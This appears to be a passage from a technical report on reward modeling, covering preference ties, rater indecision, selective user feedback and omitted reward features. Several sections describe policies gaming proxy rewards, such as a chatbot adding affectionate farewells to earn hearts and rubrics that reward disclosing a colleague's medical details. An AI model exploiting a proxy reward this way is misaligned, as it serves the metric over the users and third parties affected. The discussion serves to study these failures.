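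Dropping ties discards the raters' reports of indifference, as the contraction example from the previous section shows. In that example, an even split over 100 pairs cut the standard deviation of the weight on contractions from 1 to 0.20. Suppose the form also has an "about the same" button and the raters click it for all 100 pairs. If the developers store these answers as half votes, the standard deviation is again 0.20, because a comparison adds p(1 − p) to the precision whatever the rater answers. If they drop the ties, the standard deviation goes back to 1, the same as for private details, which no rater ever compared.

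Dropping ties can also exaggerate a preference. Suppose raters click "about the same" for 90 of 100 pairs, choose the draft with more contractions in 8 and choose the other draft in 2.

| Treatment of the 90 ties | Estimated weight | Standard deviation | Predicted chance of preferring an extra contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a vote each way | 0.12 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Dropped | 0.90 | 0.57 | 71% |

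In the second case, a policy trained on the scores has a fairly strong incentive to add contractions, although nine in ten comparisons showed no difference. Forcing raters to guess would, on average, give the same estimate as half votes, but the guesses would add noise.

A good reason to drop weak preferences is that they are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, on a five-point scale that included "about the same". They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better", but in only 58.6% (17 of 29) of those they had marked "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. That makes sense for a test, because unreliable labels would make differences between models harder to detect. In training, however, an unreliable preference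 is useful evidence that the two answers differ only slightly.

### Models that give ties a probability

Developers who record ties can replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that predicts them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the Rao–Kupper model. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B,

P(A preferred) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

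and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with log θ subtracted from the gap, so A needs a head start before the rater will choose it. When θ is 1, ties never occur.

The Davidson model gives a tie its own term:

P(A preferred) = e^(d/2) / D

P(B preferred) = e^(−d/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D

where D is the sum of the three numerators and a larger ν makes ties more common. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, recover this model as a special case of a broader one.

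Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict a tie one third of the time when two answers are equally good. The last two rows show the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn from plentiful data.

| | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 57.6% | 50.6% |
| Tie | 26.9% | 30.7% |
| B preferred | 15.5% | 18.6% |
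| Learned gap if raters must guess on ties | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Learned gap if developers drop ties | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues prove that if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and guess whenever they see a tie, the learned gap is too small. The shortfall is at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Under the same model, dropping ties makes the gap too large. Under the Davidson model, dropping ties leaves the gap correct because ν cancels from the ratio of the two preference probabilities, but the estimate uses fewer labels. Whether dropping ties distorts the scores therefore depends on how raters decide to call a tie, which developers can learn only by recording some ties.

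Liu and colleagues' experiments favor modeling ties, but the evidence is fairly thin. In a simulation with known rewards, the tie model's estimated reward gaps were closer to the true gaps by only 0.02 to 0.04 on average. The researchers then corrected for the predicted shortfall when applying DPO to the HH-RLHF data, which contain no ties. With θ = 5, a very small language model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another.

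One study had no human labels for ties, so it used two language models to judge whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model marked 847 as ties and the other 3,553. DPO with the Rao–Kupper formula improved relative to ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data grew, and clearly outperformed it when the data contained only ties. It is unclear whether the same would hold for ties that people report.

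Liu and colleagues also argue that ties must be common in HH-RLHF because ten reward models trained on it gave the two replies in many pairs nearly equal scores on average. One such pair does look like a tie: a user wants help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. In another, one reply lists themes in *Oliver Twist* and the other rambles about poverty. The small gap there could mean that people like the replies equally, or that the reward models never learned what separates them. Labeling the pair a tie because of the gap assumes that people like the replies equally, which is what the label was supposed to establish.

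A tie label also does not fix the DPO problem from the previous section, where a policy could satisfy the loss by moving all its probability to an answer outside the data. The probability of a tie depends only on the gap between the two compared answers, so the label does not determine how much total probability the policy should give them.

### Conflict and indifference

In both tie models, a tie results from a small gap in reward. But the rater from the first section, who is torn between a frank and a gentle reply to a patient with a grim prognosis, thinks the choice matters.

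Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, represent a person by several priorities, with weights that sum to 1. Their model adds up the weighted support for each option separately. If the combined support for the two options is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the combined support is above the threshold but the difference in support is less than a set fraction of the combined support, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person prefers the option with more support. In their example, people would be indifferent about whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and in conflict about whether it should hit their mother or 1,000 strangers. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in support, so it treats both cases as ties.

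Correcting a typo and asking again, as in the first section, is an example of the small-improvement test from decision theory. Hamadi and Kaci's definitions show why the test should separate conflict from indifference. If a person is indifferent between A and B, each is at least as good as the other. Let A+ be a version of A that the person prefers to A. If their preferences are transitive, A+ is at least as good as B. B cannot also be at least as good as A+, because then A would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts the preference for A+. The person must therefore prefer A+ to B. If A and B are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so this argument does not apply, and the person may be unable to rank A+ against B either.

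In a numerical example of the test applied to Flanigan and Si's model, a rater gives honesty and kindness a weight of 0.4 each and clear writing a weight of 0.2. The threshold for total support is 0.25, and the rater is in conflict if the difference is less than a quarter of the total.

| Comparison | Support for first reply | Support for second reply | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
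| Frank reply against gentle reply | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0 | Conflict |
| The same, with the frank reply written more clearly | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.20 | Conflict |
| Two nearly identical replies | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 | Indifference |
| The same, with the first reply written more clearly | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 | First reply preferred |

In this example, an improvement worth less than 0.17 would leave the rater indifferent between the nearly identical replies, because the total would stay below the threshold. Correcting a single typo may well be too small. The tester should first check that raters prefer the improved reply to the original, and then use an improvement that is noticeable but minor compared with what is at stake.

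If the rating form forces a choice, improving one reply should lead almost all indifferent raters to choose it, while conflicted raters should still split. A group whose members firmly disagree should also still split, which is another reason to record who cast each vote.

Drago and colleagues treat incomparability as a separate label from indifference and the two preferences. They give each outcome a separate reward for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. A preference becomes more likely as the sum of the reward gaps grows, and incomparability becomes more likely as the gaps differ more from one another. If one trip is 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 84% under plausible settings (α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 1 in their notation). For two trips with the same rewards on both objectives, it gives "indifferent"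 a probability of 53% and "incomparable" only 7%. Adding the two objectives into a single reward would produce a tie in both cases.

The extra label makes training harder because the loss is no longer convex, so an algorithm may settle on a suboptimal solution. The label is also not always enough to identify the separate objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that unlimited data from their model identify the sum of the objectives. But with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of separate rewards fit the labels equally well.

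Raters may also use the same label for different reasons. Drago and colleagues note that a person may find two options incomparable because the information is incomplete, the request is ambiguous, or their objectives conflict, and they model only conflict. The "can't tell" button that Christiano and colleagues offered was mostly for confusion. If developers fed those answers into a model of conflict, they would mistake confusion, such as when a pendulum had left the screen, for a clash of objectives. Separate buttons for "both matter too much to choose" and "I don't understand this" would avoid that, if raters used them properly.

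### How much a report of indecision is worth

Flanigan and Si offer some evidence that people are sometimes undecided when asked to choose. They reread 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. In 18 of the interviews, participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult. In 8, the signs appeared in at least two of the three choices.

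They then ran simulations in which each decision was a choice among five candidates, described by five features. The learner knew the features and had to estimate how much weight a person gave to each. The researchers simulated 40 people with random weights, and for each question the learner picked the most informative of 50 random comparisons.

In one set of simulations, people had to choose even when they were indifferent or in conflict, and the learner assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry behavior. When undecided, some people flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favored the candidate most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Typical decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value, but the worst decision lost 17% for people who followed their top priority, 21% for those who flipped coins and 39% for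 those who favored candidates like themselves.

In another set of simulations, people could report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had a total error in the five weights of less than 0.05 after about 25 questions and 0.014 after 100. After 100 questions, a learner that forced choices had an error of 0.16, even though its simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A learner that dropped the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34. Raising both thresholds to 0.6 made indecision more common, and the error from dropping those answers rose to 0.62. Asking more questions may never remove this error, because the remaining answers are a biased sample.

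Reports of indecision are informative because they limit the weights from two sides. A choice of A implies that A has sufficiently more support than B, but not how much more. A report of conflict implies that the two have similar support. Surprisingly, a single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. The reason to use separate buttons is therefore less about speed than about what developers do afterward. When people are indifferent, the policy can safely produce either outcome, but a conflict may be a reason to let the person affected decide.

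These savings may be optimistic. The simulated people reported their state accurately apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might click "undecided" to save effort. The gains may also be smaller when developers don't choose each question for its information value, as in most preference datasets for chatbots. A learner that had to estimate the thresholds was almost as fast as one that knew them in advance.

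### When raters disagree with each other

Disagreement between raters also shrinks the gap between scores. Suppose 80% of raters value A 3 points above B, and the other 20% value B 3 points above A. The average gap is 1.8. Raters choose A 77% of the time overall, so the Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of only 1.2. The gap shrinks even if everyone prefers A. If half the raters put A 1 point ahead and half put it 5 points ahead, the average gap is 3 and the learned gap is 1.8. A small gap in scores can therefore come from a small difference in value or a large spread of opinion. Such variation in the labels is called aleatoric uncertainty.

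Comparisons alone cannot fully separate the average from the spread. Suppose each answer's value varies across raters according to a normal distribution, independently of other answers. The chance that a randomly chosen value of A exceeds one of B is

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this chance unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the scale.

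Anchor labels, which compare a single answer with a fixed standard instead of with another answer, can show how much raters disagree about that answer. Suppose raters mark each answer as "acceptable" if they value it above 0 and as "good" if they value it above 1. If 84% call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Raters would split evenly between these two answers in a direct comparison, but the anchor labels show that the second is much more divisive. A developer might want to know that before training a policy to produce it. The method depends on raters sharing the same standards, since a mix of harsh and lenient raters would also look like a spread of opinion.

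Developers can instead avoid averaging the preferences of people who want different things. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collect "good" or "bad" labels for single clips of robot behavior, sort users into groups with similar preferences and train a reward model for each group. In simulations with few and noisy labels, the resulting policies beat a single shared policy on three measures of social welfare. The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance, and each reward model still averages over disagreements within its group.

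### Testing whether reward models recognize ties

Collecting ties is of little use if the reward model still ranks equally good answers. Malik and colleagues test for this in RewardBench 2 with 102 handwritten prompts that have several correct answers, like the rainbow question in the first section. The Ties score measures both whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

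Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 2.0, "green" at 1.2 and "brown" at 1.0. It meets the first requirement because it ranks both correct answers above the incorrect one. It fails the second because "red" and "green" are 0.8 apart, while "green" beats "brown" by only 0.2. The model would pass if it lowered "brown" to −2 and left the other scores unchanged.

Even a small reward gap between equally good answers can affect a policy. If the λ in the KL penalty is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 in favor of "red" multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by 7.4 compared with before training. The policy would lose variety even though nobody preferred one color to the other.

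Models that are good at picking the best answer are evidently not always good at recognizing equal ones. Among the models with the highest overall scores in the 2025 results, scores on the Ties test ranged from 90.6 for LMUnit-llama3.1-70b to 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was used as a judge to compare or rate answers. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 across all six parts of the benchmark but scored 81.2 on Ties.

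The test covers only indifference, and only on questions with obvious correct answers. A reward model with an excellent Ties score might still rate the two drafts about Dana equally, and the benchmark would not show whether raters had ever compared them.

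## What silence means when feedback is selective

Paid raters have to answer the form or press "skip", but users of a deployed chatbot can ignore the feedback buttons, and nearly all of them do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of answers from Meta's AI assistant get a heart, which users can leave by pressing on the answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, so 94% of the messages that did express a view were complaints. The share of bad answers could be much lower, because satisfied users mostly just ask their next question.

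### Three kinds of missing feedback

Whether developers can ignore silence depends on what causes it. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, following Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*.

Feedback is missing completely at random if every answer has the same chance of getting it. Suppose a company asks for a rating after a randomly chosen 5% of answers, and everyone it asks replies. The missing ratings would be similar to the ones it collected, so its estimates would be less precise but not biased.

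Feedback is "missing at random" if the chance of getting it depends on things the developers have recorded but not on the judgment itself. Suppose users rate half of a chatbot's spreadsheet answers and a tenth of its condolence notes, regardless of whether they like them. If 90% of users are satisfied with the spreadsheet answers and 60% with the notes, and the two tasks are equally common, the true average is 75%. The average among rated answers is 85%, because most of them are about spreadsheets. Developers can correct this by weighting each rating by 1 divided by the response rate for its task.

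The correction works only if the developers have recorded whatever affects whether people give feedback. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that chatbot users often write the prompts whose answers they judge. Medical experts ask about niche topics and like technical answers, so a reward model trained on their ratings may wrongly predict that everyone likes technical answers. To adjust for this, developers must know which users are experts, and both experts and other users must have rated each kind of answer.

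Feedback is missing not at random if the chance of getting it depends on what the judgment would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Suppose the message-drafting assistant, which has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, gives 1,000 users a discreet draft and another 1,000 a draft that discloses a colleague's diagnosis. Most users who dislike the disclosure delete that line, send the message and click neither button.

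| | Discreet drafts | Disclosing drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 600 |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs up | 80 | 120 |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 400 |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs down | 40 | 20 |
| Silent users | 880 | 860 |
| True share satisfied | 80% | 60% |
| Thumbs up as a share of clicks | 67% | 86% |
| Thumbs up as a share of all drafts | 8% | 12% |

The developers see only the clicks and the number of silent users. The disclosing drafts look better whether the developers drop the silent users or count them as dissatisfied, and a million more users would give roughly the same percentages.

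The size of the error is easy to work out when the developers drop the silent users. Let the reward be the log odds that a user is satisfied. Then

estimated reward = true reward + log(response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

For the discreet drafts, 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users respond, and the estimate falls from 1.39 to 0.69. For the disclosing drafts, the rates are 20% and 5%, and the estimate rises from 0.41 to 1.79. A low response rate doesn't cause this error by itself. If satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, the error is zero. If the ratio of their response rates is the same for two answers, the error cancels when developers compare them, so the ranking can go wrong only when the ratio differs.

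### Two rules from recommender systems

This problem arose in recommender systems long before chatbots. A streaming service records what people watched but seldom what they disliked. In *One-Class Collaborative Filtering* (2008), Rong Pan and colleagues compared two rules, "all missing as negative" and "all missing as unknown". The first rule counts a film that someone never started as one they dislike, although they may never have heard of it. Under the second, the training data contain only films that people chose, so a model that predicts that everyone likes everything fits them perfectly. Pan and colleagues got better results by counting missing entries as negatives with less weight, or by counting only a sample of them as negatives.

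In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, also from 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky scored every unwatched television program as zero, but with low confidence. In the simplest version of their formula, each pairing of a person and a program has a weight of 1 + 40r in the loss, where r is the number of times the person watched the program. The weight is 1 for an unwatched program and 41 for a program watched once.

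The researchers tested the idea on data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programs. For each household, the system ranked all the programs, and the researchers then looked up the ones the household watched for the first time in the following week. On average, those programs were 10.5% of the way down the list when watched and unwatched programs had equal weights, and 8.6% of the way down with confidence weights. Sorting by popularity gave 16.5%, and a random order would give 50%.

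If nobody has watched a program, all its entries are zeros, and the model predicts no interest in it however little confidence each zero is given. Hu and colleagues suggest varying the confidence in a zero according to its likely cause, since a viewer may have missed a program because it was on an unusual channel or aired at the same time as a favorite. A chatbot company could similarly give less weight to silence when the user never scrolled to the answer. The television test measured only what people watched, so it is weak evidence about whether they would have enjoyed programs they didn't know about.

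Both extreme rules are still used in reward modeling. Han and colleagues labeled an answer 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not, and trained a reward model on a million examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But users give a heart only when they like an answer and are also moved to react, so a policy can get more hearts either by making users like its answers more or by making them more likely to react.

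Users often left hearts at the end of a friendly conversation. Han and colleagues added the heart score to the policy's helpfulness and safety rewards, with weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3. The policy then got 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness score fell. Optimizing too hard for hearts led to repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A farewell like this probably makes a heart more likely without making the answer better.

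Peng and colleagues mostly did the opposite and discarded follow-ups that expressed no view. They kept 12,310 of these and labeled them positive because the user had praised a nearby answer on a similar topic. The final dataset had about 186,000 examples.

Neither rule handles refusals well. Users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request, so Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Discarding silence leaves the complaints of people who wanted the dangerous answer. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected about 572 labels. With these corrections, their smaller reward model scored a correct refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs, up from 28.5% without them, but accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer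 fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Where few people give feedback, a few hundred labels can evidently determine what the reward model learns.

### When silence is approval and when it is disapproval

Silence can also be deliberate. Many dog trainers give a treat for a correct move and nothing for a wrong one, so the dog learns from the missing treat that it made a mistake. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people use silence this way when they train software. Volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats that entered a field from different sides. After each move, they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

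In 93 training sessions, the trainers usually responded to both correct and wrong moves. In 125 sessions, they usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so silence meant disapproval. In 6 sessions, they usually responded to wrong moves and ignored correct ones, so silence meant approval. In the other 3, they seldom responded at all.

Loftin and colleagues describe each trainer by two probabilities: μ+, the chance of staying silent after a move that seems correct, and μ−, the chance of staying silent after a move that seems wrong. Trainers also misjudge a move with probability ε. The chance of silence is then

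(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− after a correct move

εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− after a wrong move

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the dog picks one of four directions at random, so its move has a 25% chance of being correct. Bayes' rule then gives very different conclusions from the same silence.

| Trainer's habit | μ+ | μ− | Chance that the move was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct moves, ignores wrong ones | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
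| Responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Ignores correct moves, punishes wrong ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 49% |

Silence from a trainer who only rewards is almost as informative as an explicit punishment, which would lower the chance to 8%. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption about when a trainer gives feedback will misinterpret the silence.

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, I-SABL, infers the trainer's feedback habit during training. It first treats all values of μ+ and μ− as equally likely. Explicit rewards and punishments soon show which move is correct in some situations. The algorithm then estimates how often this trainer stays silent after correct and wrong moves, and uses those rates to interpret silence in other situations. It alternates between estimating the habit and the correct moves until the estimates stop changing.

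In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues compared I-SABL with a version that assumed equal rates of silence after correct and wrong moves, and so learned nothing from silence. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with the other version. Only 26 people, all recruited through dog-training forums, finished training at least one dog.

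In an earlier study with a broader group, the version that ignored silence reached 53%. A method that also ignored silence but treated feedback as a numerical reward reached 17%, and one that counted silence as a reward of zero reached 19%. The first two methods both ignored silence, so the first did better because it treated feedback as evidence about which move was correct.

Trainers' feedback habits also vary between groups and over time. Paid trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk responded to both correct and wrong moves in about 86% of sessions, compared with 41% for the volunteers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which some trainers were told that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take it as disapproval. The agent learned well only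 if it interpreted silence the way its trainers had been told it would. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) recommends that trainers praise a good action less as the agent adopts it, because this saves effort. An algorithm that learned early in training to interpret silence as disapproval would then misinterpret it.

### Separating preference from the decision to respond

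Chatbot logs usually contain less information than these training sessions. A company may know that a user copied an answer, which suggests approval, but have no comparable sign of disapproval. Learning from confirmed positives and unlabeled cases is called positive-unlabeled learning. The simplest method assumes that satisfied users copy every answer at the same rate. If that rate is 10% and users copy 8% of answers, then 80% of the answers were satisfactory.

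Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, argue that the share varies too much for this. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a good reply in an open-ended conversation. The researchers' method, ImplicitRM, therefore estimates a propensity to respond for each answer. It models the feedback as

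observed feedback = preference × action

where each term is 0 or 1. A copy occurs only if the user is satisfied and also acts on it. This gives four groups of users, three of which look identical in the log.

Suppose the method currently estimates that 80% of users are satisfied with an answer. The last two columns give the probability that a user belongs to each group when the log shows no copy, first for a 10% chance that the user acts and then for a 90% chance.

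| Group | Copy in the log? | 10% chance of acting | 90% chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, acts | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Dissatisfied, would have acted | No | 2% | 64% |
| Satisfied, does not act | No | 78% | 29% |
| Dissatisfied, does not act | No | 20% | 7% |

If users rarely give feedback, silence lowers the estimated chance that the user was satisfied only slightly, from 80% to 78%. If they nearly always give feedback, silence lowers it to 29%.

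ImplicitRM adds two small neural networks to a language model, one to predict preference and one to predict action. In the first case above, the preference network trains on the answer that got no feedback as 78% satisfactory and 22% unsatisfactory, while the action network trains on it as 2% acting and 98% not acting. An answer that the user copied counts as fully positive for both networks. After each update, the method recalculates the group probabilities and trains again.

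Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known ratings. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explained. The middle column gives the best result among 14 other methods for biased, unlabeled or noisy data.

| Dataset | Silence as negative | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
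| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM raised R² on UltraFeedback from 0.146 to 0.521, but another method had already reached 0.475, so most of the improvement does not depend on ImplicitRM's particular design. The gap between ImplicitRM and treating silence as negative shrank as a larger share of satisfied users responded, from about 0.65 at 10% to 0.10 at 90%.

R² may exaggerate the practical benefit. Suppose a random 10% of satisfied users respond. A model that treats silence as negative learns a score of 0.08 for an answer that satisfies 80% of users and 0.06 for one that satisfies 60%. These scores are far too low, which reduces R², but their order is correct, and best-of-N selection uses only the order.

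The results from training policies are more informative. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with part of the feedback hidden, then used them to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. An AI judge measured how safely the resulting policies responded to harmful requests.

| Safety benchmark | Silence as negative | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
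| StrongReject | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

A second, smaller policy model scored 6 to 9 points higher with ImplicitRM than with the approach that treats silence as negative feedback. The judge counted refusals as safe, so these tests would not detect whether the policies had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

### What the copies cannot show

These experiments simulated silence. Wang and colleagues took complete ratings, split them at the median into positive and negative, and hid some of the positives. The UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4. The simulated users always acted if satisfied and acted half the time if not. Random masking then set the share of satisfied users whose approval appeared in the data.

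As described, this masking did not depend on the type of answer. The experiments therefore seem not to test the situation that motivates the method, where people copy one good answer far more often than another they like equally well.

Without further assumptions, real copy data cannot show whether users who didn't copy an answer were dissatisfied or were satisfied but didn't act. If users copy an answer 8% of the time, 80% may be satisfied and 10% of those copy it, or 10% may be satisfied and 80% of those copy it. Both explanations fit the log equally well, however many users it covers. Swapping the outputs of ImplicitRM's two networks would not change the probability of the observed data either, so the data do not determine which network has learned preference.

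Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. But calculating those probabilities requires knowing the true preference and propensity, which the method is supposed to find. This is less of a problem for I-SABL because explicit rewards and punishments reveal some correct moves independently of the silence.

Developers can make the problem solvable by adding an assumption, such as a single response rate for all satisfied users, but that assumption can fail. In the disclosure example, assuming a 10% response rate means dividing the 8% and 12% thumbs-up rates by 10%, which gives satisfaction rates of 80% and an impossible 120%.

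A weaker assumption is that the response rate of satisfied users depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Developers then cannot tell how many users are satisfied, but the answer that users copy more often is still the better one, because satisfied users respond at the same rate to both answers. This assumption might be reasonable for two spreadsheet formulas that differ only in correctness, but it is much less plausible if one answer ends with an affectionate farewell.

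### Ignoring silence, modeling it or asking

Developers can safely drop silent users if they choose at random whom to ask and nearly everyone replies. They can also do so if whether a user responds depends only on recorded features, as long as they reweight the ratings and have ratings from every relevant group. To rank answers to the same prompt, they can drop silent users if the ratio of response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users is the same for each answer.

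Modeling silence requires evidence beyond the silence itself about people's response habits. This could be explicit feedback from the same person, as in the dog-training task, or a survey of users whose clicks are already on record. The habits must also stay fairly stable, so a change to the feedback button or the chatbot's tone is a reason to check them again.

If whether users give feedback depends on their hidden judgment in an unknown way that differs between answers, the only remedy is to ask the silent users. In the disclosure example, the clicks alone are consistent with satisfaction rates from 8% to 96% for the discreet drafts and from 12% to 98% for the disclosing ones. If the company asks 100 randomly chosen silent users of each kind of draft and all of them reply, on average 82 of those with discreet drafts and 56 of those with disclosing drafts would say they were satisfied. Combining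 these answers with the clicks gives estimates of about 80% and 60%, with standard errors of 3 and 4 percentage points. If many of the 100 don't reply, the same problem remains on a smaller scale.

Even a perfect survey of users would leave out Dana, the colleague whose chemotherapy the draft mentions. She never sees the feedback buttons, so her chance of clicking one is zero whatever she thinks of the message. To learn what people in her position think, the company would have to ask them.

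## Treating unlabeled outcomes as zero

Until the company asks people in Dana's position, it has to score the draft that mentions her chemotherapy without their answers. The simplest choice is zero, which it can apply in two ways. If it gives disclosure zero weight, the draft keeps the 1.3 it gets for its other qualities and beats the discreet draft's 1.2. If it gives the whole draft a default reward of zero, the draft loses.

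### When an omitted feature goes to its extreme

A zero weight on a feature gives the policy no direct incentive to change it, but optimizing everything else can still push the feature to an extreme. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a system optimizes a reward that includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint, such as limited time or attention, prevents all of them from rising together. Lowering any one attribute allows the others to rise.

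Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute not included in the reward is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without losing reward and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. The reward would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement. These two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and no attribute can fall below 0.

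| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The feed improves at first because it began with too little revenue and engagement, but it ends up worse than it started. A feed that had started with a true value of 10 would still have gained overall, so driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always harmful.

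A second theorem gives two conditions under which harm is unlimited, meaning that the true value can end up below any given level. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less and less valuable, relative to the resources it uses, as it grows. Second, an attribute that the reward omits must be able to fall far enough. Harm is not unlimited if, say, the true value is a + c and the constraint is a + c ≤ 10. Optimizing a reward that includes only a then moves resources from c to a indefinitely, but the true value stays at 10.

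It is unclear how well this model describes chatbots, and the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised a similar concern about real-world settings. The argument holds only if the omitted feature competes with something the reward counts. Privacy often competes with completeness, because a complete explanation may require a private detail. Correct spelling hardly competes with accuracy, so a policy gains little by misspelling words even if the reward ignores spelling. The theorems also describe unlimited optimization, whereas a KL penalty or early stopping usually limits it.

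The results for the medical system from the first section are similarly mixed. When the reward covered only accuracy, disclosures became somewhat less common rather than rising toward 100%, but they remained far more common than when the reward included privacy terms.

Rubric-based rewards, which award points for items on a checklist, explicitly give zero weight to any quality not on the list. Suppose a rubric for workplace messages gives 3 points for the correct day, 2 for a reason and 1 for politeness. The draft about Dana's chemotherapy scores 6, while a polite draft that says only that the meeting has moved to Thursday scores 4. The points for a reason reward the policy for disclosing private details, although no item mentions disclosure. A penalty for private details would fix this, but only if the rubric's writer thought to include one.

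People who draft contracts face the same difficulty. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), they sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect a third party with better information to fill them later. A reward function has no such third party unless developers provide one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first is for the system to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any increase in a suitably chosen reward is a real improvement. But this requires the system to protect attributes nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and never lowers an unmentioned attribute without using the resources this frees. Without that last assumption, switching the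 system off immediately gives the best guarantee.

### How the zero point decides the winner

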